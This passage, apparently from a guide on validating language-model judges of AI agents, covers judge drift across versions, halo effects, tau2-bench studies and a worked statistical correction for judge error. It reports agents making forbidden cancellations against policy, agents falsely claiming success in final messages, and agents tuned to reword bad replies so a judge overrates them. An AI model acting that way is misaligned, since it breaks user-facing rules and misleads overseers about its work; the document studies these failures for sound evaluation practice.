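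Sunkavalli had predicted that such changes would go unnoticed because severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same. This prediction also failed, because weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. For instance, it fell by about 0.11 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Unlike correlation, weighted kappa penalises a constant gap between two raters, so a developer who tracks it may notice the change, but can't tell from it whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

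Amazon hosted all the judges in the audit, so changes to its servers could have contributed to the shifts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem by using fixed copies of openly available models to score machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3, but on ordinary proposals the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test through OpenAI's service, GPT-5.5 was clearly stricter than GPT-5.4. Newer judges are therefore not always harsher, contrary to common belief.

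A third pair of versions shows that an average can miss the most serious failures. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing good work from bad. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Its scores were also more lenient on average than those of version 3.1, so a dashboard tracking the average would have shown a modest improvement.

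Some updates make little difference. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on three sets of pairwise comparisons, and none of the nine tests showed a reliable change in accuracy. A judge's severity also matters less in pairwise grading, because a judge that is equally harsh on both replies can still pick the better one.

### Re-scoring a fixed set

A developer can find out whether the agent or the judge has changed by having the judge re-score a fixed set of old replies. Changes to the agent can't affect those texts, so if their scores move by more than the usual run-to-run variation, the judge has changed.

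Scoring the same 20 texts with two versions of a judge can be enough to detect a shift in scores. In Sunkavalli's test, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift between the Opus versions needed about 100. Small shifts need more essays because a new version doesn't change every score by the same amount. In the pair of versions where these changes varied least, their standard deviation was 47 points, so the average change over 20 essays is uncertain by 47/√20, or about 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than twice that. With 100 essays, the uncertainty falls to 4.7 points, about a quarter of the shift.

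This check doesn't require human scores, because it compares the judge's new results with its earlier ones. But the developer does need human scores to find out which version scores more like people do and to set a new correction.

Continuous monitoring can require more anchors. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a company that grades chatbot replies and switches its judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-scored anchors and one re-scored for every five new replies, the monitor identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new replies, it did so in only 4. When Li instead lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the monitor using the smaller set wrongly attributed the drop to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores on new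 replies triggered an alarm before the anchor scores did.

In the same simulation, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Testing on a fixed schedule, with a test that corrects for the number of checks, avoids most of these false alarms.

The check should also cover more than the average. Zhang and Yang recommend checking first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed more than it would on a rerun of the same version, and last whether the average has moved. Adding or subtracting a constant corrects only a shift in the average. Gemma 4, for example, was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no constant could have made the two versions match.

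Developers can postpone these problems by pinning the judge, which means requesting a dated version rather than a name that the provider may later assign to a different model. But providers withdraw old versions. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and set 30 November as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5. Both were judges in the audit. Access can end sooner on other platforms. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* rules for models launched since September 2026, customers may lose access to an outgoing model if they don't use it for 15 days. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 on Amazon's platform partway through the study, before the model had graded the English essays.

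A developer should therefore score the fixed set with both versions while both are available, and keep the results. It may no longer be possible to set the temperature to 0 for this check, since Anthropic removed that option from the October 2026 version of its API. This matters little for severity, because the judges' average scores in the audit differed by at most 9 points in 1,000 between temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

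### The politeness of the judge's prompt

Even a pinned judge can change in severity if somebody edits its prompt. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, September 2026) tested whether the politeness of the prompt matters. Eight models rated the relevance of passages to search queries on a scale from 0 to 3. The rubric stayed the same, but the text around it had five levels of politeness, from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential, with three wordings of each.

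Only DeepSeek V4 Flash responded clearly to the prompt's tone. It was about half a point too lenient with the neutral prompt and became stricter with both the rudest and the most deferential ones. Its kappa with human ratings rose from 0.43 to about 0.48 in both cases. This doesn't mean that it judged better, because any added strictness would bring a lenient judge's scores closer to people's and would make a harsh judge worse.

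Most of the other judges barely changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement was lower under the most deferential prompts, but one wording caused the drop, and two equally polite wordings didn't. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of politeness. Developers have little reason to look for the ideal level of courtesy, but they should re-score the fixed set after any change to the prompt, even if the rubric stays the same.

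### Halo

In the Portuguese part of the audit, each call produced scores for all five competencies, so a halo effect was possible. Halo is harder to measure than severity because the competencies themselves can be correlated. For example, students who organise their arguments well often have better grammar too. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, found that a model's overall score for a piece of writing sometimes matched human scores for one quality better than the model's own score for that quality did. A high correlation with people's clarity scores is therefore weak evidence that a judge has assessed clarity separately.

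Sunkavalli estimated each score from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then examined the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and estimated scores. If a judge's residuals for grammar and organisation tend to be high or low together, that suggests halo. The average correlation between residuals was 0.26 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained raters on two of the English sets. By the preregistered rule, the judges narrowly showed more halo than the trained raters.

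That comparison mixed different languages and rubrics. Sunkavalli later had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the raters, and the result reversed. On one set, the median for judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The raters' figures had also risen sharply even though their scores had not changed, because the estimate depends on which other scores are included. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved.

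There is clearer evidence that grading each competency in a separate call reduces halo. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays this way, the median correlation between leftovers fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This supports grading one criterion per call, as the refund template does, although less halo doesn't by itself make each score more accurate. Separate calls are most useful when a developer reads the scores separately, for instance to decide whether an agent needs warmer replies or clearer explanations.

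## Airline and retail agents: polite conversations that hid broken rules

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation and says the cancellation was already approved. The airline's policy forbids the cancellation, so the agent should refuse. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and a language model grades the transcript as a success.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, uses this conversation to introduce a comparison of four ways to grade an agent. The study's judges graded whether the agent had handled the request correctly, not its tone. The results still matter to anyone who measures tone, because people can easily mistake a pleasant conversation for a successful one.

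### How tau2-bench tests an agent

Im's conversations come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks described in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays the customer by following written instructions. The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records in a mock database. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of the agent's twelve tools can change it.

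In many tasks the right response is to change nothing. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running such tests, includes an example. The customer wants to cancel a flight, possibly more than 24 hours after booking. If the agent refuses, she is instructed to argue that somebody told her she didn't need insurance. The list of expected actions is empty, and a note says the agent should refuse.

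Im used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under four conditions, one without safeguards and three with increasingly strict ones. That makes 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 conversations. Four automatic methods graded all of them:

- The *database score* compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct result for the task.
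- The *judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, including the tool calls, and returns a pass or a fail. It sees neither the policy nor the correct result.
- The *judge with the policy* is the same model with the policy document added to its prompt.
- The *simple rule* checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The agent passes if the two answers match. No language model is involved.

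Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations independently, without seeing any of the automatic grades. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. They then met to settle their disagreements.

### A consistent judge that passed almost everything

The judge graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the database score on only 56.2% of conversations.

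In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the database score failed. The database score failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge passed 929 of them. The judge failed only 17 that the database score passed. The judge passed about 96% of all conversations and the database score passed 53%. Two graders with those pass rates would agree 53% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.07. The high pass rate also makes the judge's consistency less impressive, because two unrelated sets of verdicts with so many passes would match about 90% of the time.

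But the database score isn't always right. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page about the benchmark's predecessor, lists known problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Sierra, the company that makes the benchmark, has corrected wrong expected actions in some of the tasks. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12%.

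The human labels help show which grader was wrong. Im weighted the 120 conversations to represent all 2,160. The database score matched the human label on whether the agent handled the task correctly in 82% of conversations, the simple rule in 77%, the judge with the policy in 62% and the judge without it in 58%. Passing every conversation would have matched the label in 57%, so the judge did barely better than that on this question. Most of its errors were passes that should have been fails.

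### The forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed the database when it should not have, according to the human labels. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy.

Im then repeated the test with longer inputs and two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also shows how often each grader failed the 55 conversations that the human labels counted as correct on all three questions:

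| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database score | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, a judge has little chance of recognising a forbidden cancellation, because the conversation shows only a customer making a request and the agent carrying it out. The judge's prompt also included the simulated customer's instructions, which may have made it more likely to count a granted request as a success.

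But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the two weaker models did no better when they had the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol did use the policy and caught every forbidden change, but it became so strict that it also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. A developer who tested it only on forbidden changes would have missed those errors.

People also found the policy hard to apply. Kappa between the two human labellers on policy compliance was 0.32. After they met to clarify the criterion and relabelled all 120 conversations, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa barely changed, at 0.31. No automatic grader matched the final labels on this question more often than labelling every conversation "compliant" would have. The failure on forbidden changes is clearer, because the database score, the simple rule and the human labels all identified the same 11 conversations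 as wrong.

### What limits the result

With only 11 cases, each judge's pass rate is uncertain. If the cases were independent, a judge that passed all 11 could have a true rate of passing such changes as low as about 72%, and one that passed 6 could have a rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Several cases may also be repeated attempts at the same task, which would widen these ranges. GPT-4.1 mini's leniency is well supported, because it also passed hundreds of other conversations that failed on the database score. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged only the 120 labelled conversations, so their results are less certain.

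All the judges came from one company, and newer models may do better. The agents are also old. Without safeguards, they made forbidden changes in 19% of airline conversations and under 1% of retail ones. Newer agents may make fewer.

The simple rule had an advantage that a live service usually lacks, because the benchmark states in advance whether each task calls for a change. That is half the answer when the question is whether the agent should have cancelled. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That works for a request such as "What is my baggage allowance?", which should never change a booking, but the policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, so the rule would have to check the fare and the booking date.

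The rule also doesn't check what the agent changed, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation passes as long as the task called for some change. Human labelers judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data in 53 conversations. The rule caught 24 of these, and the database score caught 40.

### Did politeness mislead the judge?

We can't tell this from Im's results. The forbidden cancellation ended politely, but so did many successful conversations, and nobody tested the same cancellation with a curt agent. The study also doesn't show that tone scores were wrong, since a judge would probably have been right to grade the agent's tone as good.

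*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a larger study of the same benchmark, gives some evidence about confident wording rather than politeness. It covers 9,876 conversations by agents from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed success in its last message, as in "your refund has been processed". Five judges tried to tell samples of these false successes from real successes.

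Advani measured the judges' performance with AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 with any of the prompts. Three of the judges were also much more likely to accept a failure when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

This suggests that judges rely on what the agent says about its own work. But removing the last message barely helped: the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.58 to 0.64, and another judge got worse. In a small further test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success, and roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts changed. The rewriting changed both what the messages claimed and how they sounded, so this test doesn't isolate tone either.

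A developer could run the missing experiment with little effort. They would take conversations with known outcomes, rewrite the agent's messages to be warmer or more curt without changing any facts or tool calls, and check whether the judge's verdicts on success change.

### Judging from incomplete transcripts

A judge may also fail because its prompt omits some of the evidence. In the main experiment, Im's judge saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the software removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Of the 120 labelled conversations, 57 were longer than that. When Im supplied the full text, GPT-4.1 mini still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and all 11 with it, so the cuts don't explain those errors.

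They did cause trouble elsewhere in the study. One of the safeguards used a language model to check each change before the agent made it. The checking model received only the latest messages, up to 800 characters of each. In one retail conversation, the customer was entitled to change an order because it was still pending, but the order's status began at character 950 of the tool result and was cut off. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed the status, and the safeguard then ended the conversation. The conversation failed on the database score, but the judge, which read a polite exchange, passed it.

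Real customer-service logs can have gaps as well. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where human agents took over when an AI agent ran into difficulty. A Qwen model graded the human agents' messages in 7,541 chats on empathy, questions asked, solutions offered, and initiative.

To validate the model, two research assistants graded 500 chats for each measure without seeing the model's labels, then agreed on a final label for each chat. The model matched these labels 95% of the time for empathy, with a kappa of 0.88, and kappa for the other three qualities was between 0.86 and 0.90. Agreement was much closer than in the Northwestern study of empathy, but the task was easier, because the empathy scale had only three levels, which roughly separated mechanical, templated and personal replies,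 and the assistants used the same rubric and examples as the model. This is still good evidence that a judge with a well-tested rubric can grade empathy, narrowly defined, in real customer service.

In one of the few chats where the judge and the assistants disagreed, a customer couldn't pay for an order, sent a screenshot and then reported that the suggested solutions hadn't worked. The log marked the human agent's next reply as "Missing". The judge rated the agent as not having taken the initiative, and the assistants gave the opposite rating.

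Wang and colleagues treat this as an error by the judge, caused by the incomplete log. But the assistants hadn't seen the missing reply either and were inferring what it probably contained. The judge's prompt called for lower scores when there was too little evidence, so the judge criticized the human agent because of a gap in the log. An UNKNOWN verdict, like the one in the refund template, would have been more accurate.

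Developers should therefore check the log before they call the judge. Code can detect an empty message, a missing attachment or a transcript that exceeds the length limit, and mark the conversation as incomplete so that the agent doesn't get a low score because of the gap.

### Good style and bad law

The Polish National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a legal judgment as part of an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam. The official examining committee graded their answers, and so did GPT-4o, which received the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

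| Model that wrote the answer | Language, of 10: committee | Language, of 10: judge | Substance, of 90: committee | Substance, of 90: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 8 | 23 | 82 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 77 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The committee failed all three answers, but the judge gave each at least 85. Their scores differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every answer 0 out of 30 and the judge gave each 28.

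The judge's much better results for language somewhat overstate its ability to grade it. It gave all three answers the same 8 points, although the committee considered Bielik's answer far worse written than the other two. The judge and the committee agreed perfectly on clarity, but they gave every answer 1 out of 2, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge can tell a clear answer from an unclear one.

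The professional look of the answers impressed the committee at first, but it found legal errors on closer reading. The same look may have influenced GPT-4o, especially because it graded every criterion in one call, so its impression of one criterion could have affected its scores on the others (a halo effect). The experiment can't confirm this, and three answers graded by one older model are weak evidence about judges in general.

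The scores show that listing style and substance as separate criteria isn't enough. The judge's substance scores were wrong, since language was worth only 10 points and good style could not have produced the high totals directly.

### Reporting tone, clarity and outcome separately

The Taobao study shows why a company needs more than one measure. The table gives the judge's average scores for human agents after they took over a chat:

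| Why the human agent took over | Empathy (1 to 3) | Solutions offered (1 to 3) | Took the initiative (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request was beyond the AI agent | 1.73 | 1.86 | 0.58 |
| Human agent chose to step in | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.57 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.44 |

Empathy was about the same in all three groups, so tracking it alone would not have shown that human agents offered less specific solutions to frustrated customers and took the initiative less often. These customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within a week than customers in similar chats that human agents handled from the start, and their ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale.

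Tracking only outcomes would also have missed a difference in customer ratings. When the AI agent finished a chat without help, customers returned about as often as after comparable chats with human agents, but rated the service 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI agent communicated.

Averaging the measures hides both kinds of problem. Suppose a company tests two versions of an agent on the same 200 tasks:

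| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| Polite | 150 (75%) | 190 (95%) |
| Clear | 150 (75%) | 190 (95%) |
| Average of the three | 80% | 90% |

The average rises by 10 points even though the number of failed tasks has doubled from 20 to 40. The company should first set a minimum for correct outcomes, then compare tone and clarity only between versions that meet it. It should also count forbidden changes separately and set a stricter limit on them, because one wrongly cancelled flight can do more harm than several slow answers.

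Evaluators should use the database to determine the outcome wherever possible. In a live service without an answer key, code can still check definite conditions, such as whether a refund exists or whether the agent cancelled a booking after the deadline. People can review a sample of the cases that need interpretation. If a language model is the only grader of success, evaluators should label the figure "success as estimated by a judge" and report the judge's measured error rates beside it.

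A false statement, such as a promise of a refund that doesn't exist, should count as a failed outcome however clear it is.

Breaking down the tone scores by outcome also helps. The company can count polite failures to see how many problems it would miss by reading for tone alone. It also needs to report correct refusals separately, because an agent that has to say no may sound less warm than one that breaks the rules to please the customer. If the company mixes the two groups, it could end up preferring the agent that wrongly cancelled the flight.

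## Validating a judge before using its scores: a worked example

To measure a judge's error rates, a company needs replies graded by both the judge and people. In this example, an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer questions about deliveries, returns and refunds, and wants to know what share of the agent's replies have an acceptable tone. The shop and its figures are invented, but the methods come from published work.

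### Writing the criterion and labelling a sample

The shop first drafts the criterion as "Is the reply polite and empathetic?" This combines two questions, so it has no clear answer when a reply is courteous but cold. The shop replaces it with a single question, "Does the reply treat the customer with respect and take the problem seriously?" A reply passes if it does and fails if it blames the customer, brushes the problem aside or talks down to them.

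The shop then collects 300 replies, each with the conversation that led up to it. Most of the agent's replies are fine, so a random sample would contain few bad ones to test the judge on. To get more, the shop includes extra replies from conversations that customers rated poorly. It splits the 300 at random into 100 for working out the rubric and 200 for testing the judge.

Two people label the first 100 separately:

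| | Second person accepts | Second person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First person accepts | 62 | 15 |
| First person rejects | 9 | 14 |

They agree on 76 replies, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.38. They go through the 24 disputed replies together and find that most are of two kinds. One person accepted "We're sorry for any inconvenience" as taking the problem seriously and the other didn't. They also differed over bare factual answers, such as "Yes, until 6 pm" to a customer who had asked about Saturday deliveries. So they add two rules. An apology counts only if the reply also names the problem, and a neutral answer passes if the customer hasn't reported a problem.

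A change like this is normal. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria and looks for automated checks that match the user's grades. The practitioners graded lists of names and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the lists but worked out those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others at first failed any list containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also admitted giving some bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones.

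A study of nine people doing one small task can't show how much criteria drift in general, and extracting names is very different from judging tone. But tone is vaguer than proper nouns, so criteria probably drift at least as much when people grade it. The practical lesson is to grade some replies before settling the rubric and to recheck the old labels whenever a rule changes, which the shop does with its first 100 replies.

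Using the new rules, the two people label the other 200 replies separately and agree on 180 of them, with a kappa of 0.76. They discuss the remaining 20 and settle on a final label for each, giving a total of 140 acceptable replies and 60 unacceptable ones.

### How much a better rubric can help

Real graders may improve less than the shop's did. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' verdicts on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used 60,896 of these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to study why physicians disagree. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

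The choice of criterion affected whether an answer passed, but explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Nearly all of the rest was specific to the case. Strict and lenient physicians weren't the main reason for the disagreement, since differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven unusual graders barely changed the disagreement rate. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split over borderline ones, although this is partly because the researchers used the same votes to measure quality and disagreement.

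The odds that graders disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so fixing it won't make graders unanimous. It is easy to fix, though, so the shop has good reason to show its labellers the whole conversation, and the judge should see the same material.

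### Testing the judge on unseen replies

The shop writes a judge prompt from the revised rubric and adjusts the wording until its verdicts on the first 100 replies look right. The final prompt fails 25 of the 30 unacceptable replies in that set. This result is flattering, because the shop picked the prompt for doing well on exactly those replies. So it leaves the prompt alone and runs it once on the other 200, which are the calibration set:

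| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 133 | 24 | 157 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, here 133/140, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails, 36/60, or 0.60.

The judge's verdicts match people's on 84.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.60, but the judge passes two of every five replies that people find unacceptable. Borderline cases alone don't explain these errors, because the judge passed 17 of the 50 replies that both people had rejected before any discussion.

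The shop could now improve the prompt, but it would need fresh labels to test the new version, since the 200 would no longer be unseen. Suppose it instead keeps this judge and tries to allow for its errors.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

The judge grades 1,000 randomly chosen replies and passes 85%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how to use a pass rate like this to estimate the share of replies that people would accept. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen derived the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests.

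A reply that the judge passes is either an acceptable one that it graded correctly or an unacceptable one that it missed. Therefore:

judge pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

judge pass rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judge pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

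For the shop this is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. To check this, suppose 818 of the 1,000 replies are acceptable. The judge passes 95% of those, which is 777, and 40% of the 182 unacceptable ones, which is 73. The total is 850, which matches the 85% pass rate.

The raw score is only 3 points too high, even though the judge passes many bad replies, because it also fails some good ones and the two kinds of error partly cancel. With these error rates, they cancel completely when about 89% of replies are acceptable. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. If only half of the replies were acceptable, the judge would pass about 68%.

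### Where the uncertainty comes from

The 82% is an estimate built on three other estimates, and each has a sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine them as follows, where n is the number of replies the judge graded:

variance = [A + B + C] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = judge pass rate × (1 − judge pass rate) / n
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / (number of unacceptable replies in the calibration set)
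- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (number of acceptable replies in the calibration set)

| Source of uncertainty | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A: the 1,000 replies the judge graded | 0.00013 | 26% |
| B: specificity, from 60 replies | 0.00013 | 27% |
| C: sensitivity, from 140 replies | 0.00023 | 47% |

The three add up to 0.00049. Dividing by 0.55² gives a variance of 0.0016, so the standard error is 0.040. The 95% interval extends about 8 points either side, from 74% to 90%. Lee and colleagues also add a small adjustment for limited samples, which doesn't change these rounded figures.

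A developer who ignored the judge's errors would have reported 85%, with an interval from 83% to 87%. That interval is narrow because it accounts only for sampling error in the judge's scores, not for the judge's mistakes.

Sensitivity contributes the most uncertainty, even though it is higher than specificity, because over 80% of the replies are acceptable and a small error in estimating it affects many of them. Having the judge grade an unlimited number of replies would shrink the margin only from 8 points to 7. More labels would help slowly, and the shop would need about 1,000 of them to get the margin down to 5 points. Improving a weak judge usually helps more than measuring its errors more precisely. With the original 200 labels, raising the judge's specificity from 0.60 to 0.90 would bring the margin slightly below 5 points, because the denominator of the fraction would be much larger.

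How should the labels be divided between good and bad replies? Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each, then aiming for this ratio of unacceptable to acceptable replies:

(1 / judge pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

With the shop's figures, the ratio is 0.176 × √8, or about one to two, so its split of 60 to 140 is close to ideal. The shop would have had to label about 330 randomly sampled replies to find 60 unacceptable ones.

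### When the formula breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is as likely to pass a bad reply as a good one. The shop's judge has a J of 0.55. If J were 0.05, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate would become a 20-point error in the corrected rate. If J were 0, the formula would have no answer, because the verdicts would contain no information about the replies.

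The formula can also give an impossible result. A judge with the shop's error rates should pass 40% of replies if all are bad and 95% if all are good, so its pass rate should fall between those figures. If it passed 97%, the formula would estimate that 104% of replies were good. Lee and colleagues cut intervals off at 0% and 100%, but an estimate well outside that range suggests that the error rates are wrong for these replies.

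The correction mainly assumes that the judge passes the same share of good replies, and the same share of bad ones, in the calibration set as elsewhere. The proportions of good and bad replies may differ. They do here because the shop added poorly rated conversations to the calibration set, so only 70% of its replies are acceptable. The judge passes 78.5% of them, which is 8.5 points too many. Subtracting those 8.5 points from 85% would give 76.5%, which is too low because the calibration set has a larger share of bad replies for the judge to pass by mistake.

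But extra sampling can also break the assumption. Replies that led to poor ratings may be blatantly rude, which a judge catches more easily than subtle condescension. The real specificity would then be lower than 0.60, and the true pass rate lower than 82%. Above all, the shop must not pick extra replies because the judge failed them, since that would make specificity look higher than it is.

The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. If both labellers miss the same problems, such as wording that offends older customers, the corrected rate will contain the same error.

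### A new version of the agent

The shop now tells its agent to be warmer, and most replies begin with something like "I completely understand how frustrating this must be." The judge passes 89% of the new version's replies, up from 85%.

With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.89 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, which is also 89%. The agent appears to have improved by 7 points, from 82%. This is more than the 4 points in the raw scores, because the formula divides any difference by 0.55.

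But suppose the judge now passes many dismissive replies because they open with sympathy. If specificity has fallen to 0.40, the true rate is (0.89 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.29/0.35, or 83%, and most of the gain disappears. At a specificity of 0.38 there would be no gain at all. At 0.30 the true rate would be 76%, making the new version worse than the old one despite its higher score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real models. He had judges grade two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen 2.5's (0.38), and its raw scores put Gemma 3 about 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this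 false gap to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded a tie.

In maths, the judge's error rates for the two models didn't differ significantly, and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 about 9 points behind. So a developer can't assume that the old error rates are safe to use just because a small check found no clear change. Even if specificity has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, measuring it on another 60 unacceptable replies will show the shop a statistically significant drop only about six times in ten.

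Fiedler compared different models on factual questions, and two versions of one agent will usually be more alike than Gemma and Qwen. But a change meant to alter tone alters what a tone judge responds to, so the shop should label a fresh sample of the new version's replies before it announces an improvement.

Fresh labels may not answer the question either. With another 140 acceptable and 60 unacceptable replies and a specificity of 0.40, the interval for the new version would run from about 71% to 95%, and the shop still wouldn't know whether its customers are better off.

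### Tuning an agent to the judge's score

The problem gets worse if the shop uses the judge's score as a target. Of the 182 unacceptable replies in the first 1,000, the judge catches 109 and misses 73. If the shop works on the agent until the judge passes every reply, two things could happen.

In the good case, every reply that the judge failed becomes one that people would accept. The score rises to 100% and the true rate to 93%. This is a real improvement, but the judge still passes all 73 of the remaining bad replies. Its specificity for this version is zero, so it can't help the shop find them.

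In the bad case, the agent learns to reword the 109 bad replies so that the judge rates them higher. The score rises from 85% to 96%, but the true rate stays at 82%.

Real tuning is probably a mixture of the two. The score doesn't distinguish them, because wording that reliably earns an undeserved pass raises it as much as a real improvement does. Such wording is also often easier to find. The same thing happens on a small scale when a developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. If all ten are equally good, the winner is the one whose replies the judge overrated the most.

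In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained open models on medical data and graded them on HealthBench with a language model as the judge. Their largest model rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but the trained models also wrote longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. The biggest gains were in completeness, while communication quality fell for four of the six models. The researchers hadn't trained the models to raise the judge's score, so this isn't a direct test of tuning to a judge, but it suggests that a total score can easily rise partly for reasons a user might not welcome.

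The shop can still use the judge during development, but it should keep some human-labelled conversations out of the tuning and have people grade the final version. It can also let people choose the training examples. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, a benchmark of complaint handling, where they trained a small model on dialogues they had selected by hand. Its score for how it treated customers rose from 2.85 to 3.69 out of 5, above the 3.11 of the much larger GPT-5. Because people picked the examples, this gain is less likely to come from exploiting flaws in the judge, though human grades for the trained model would be needed to confirm this.

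### How published benchmarks choose their judges
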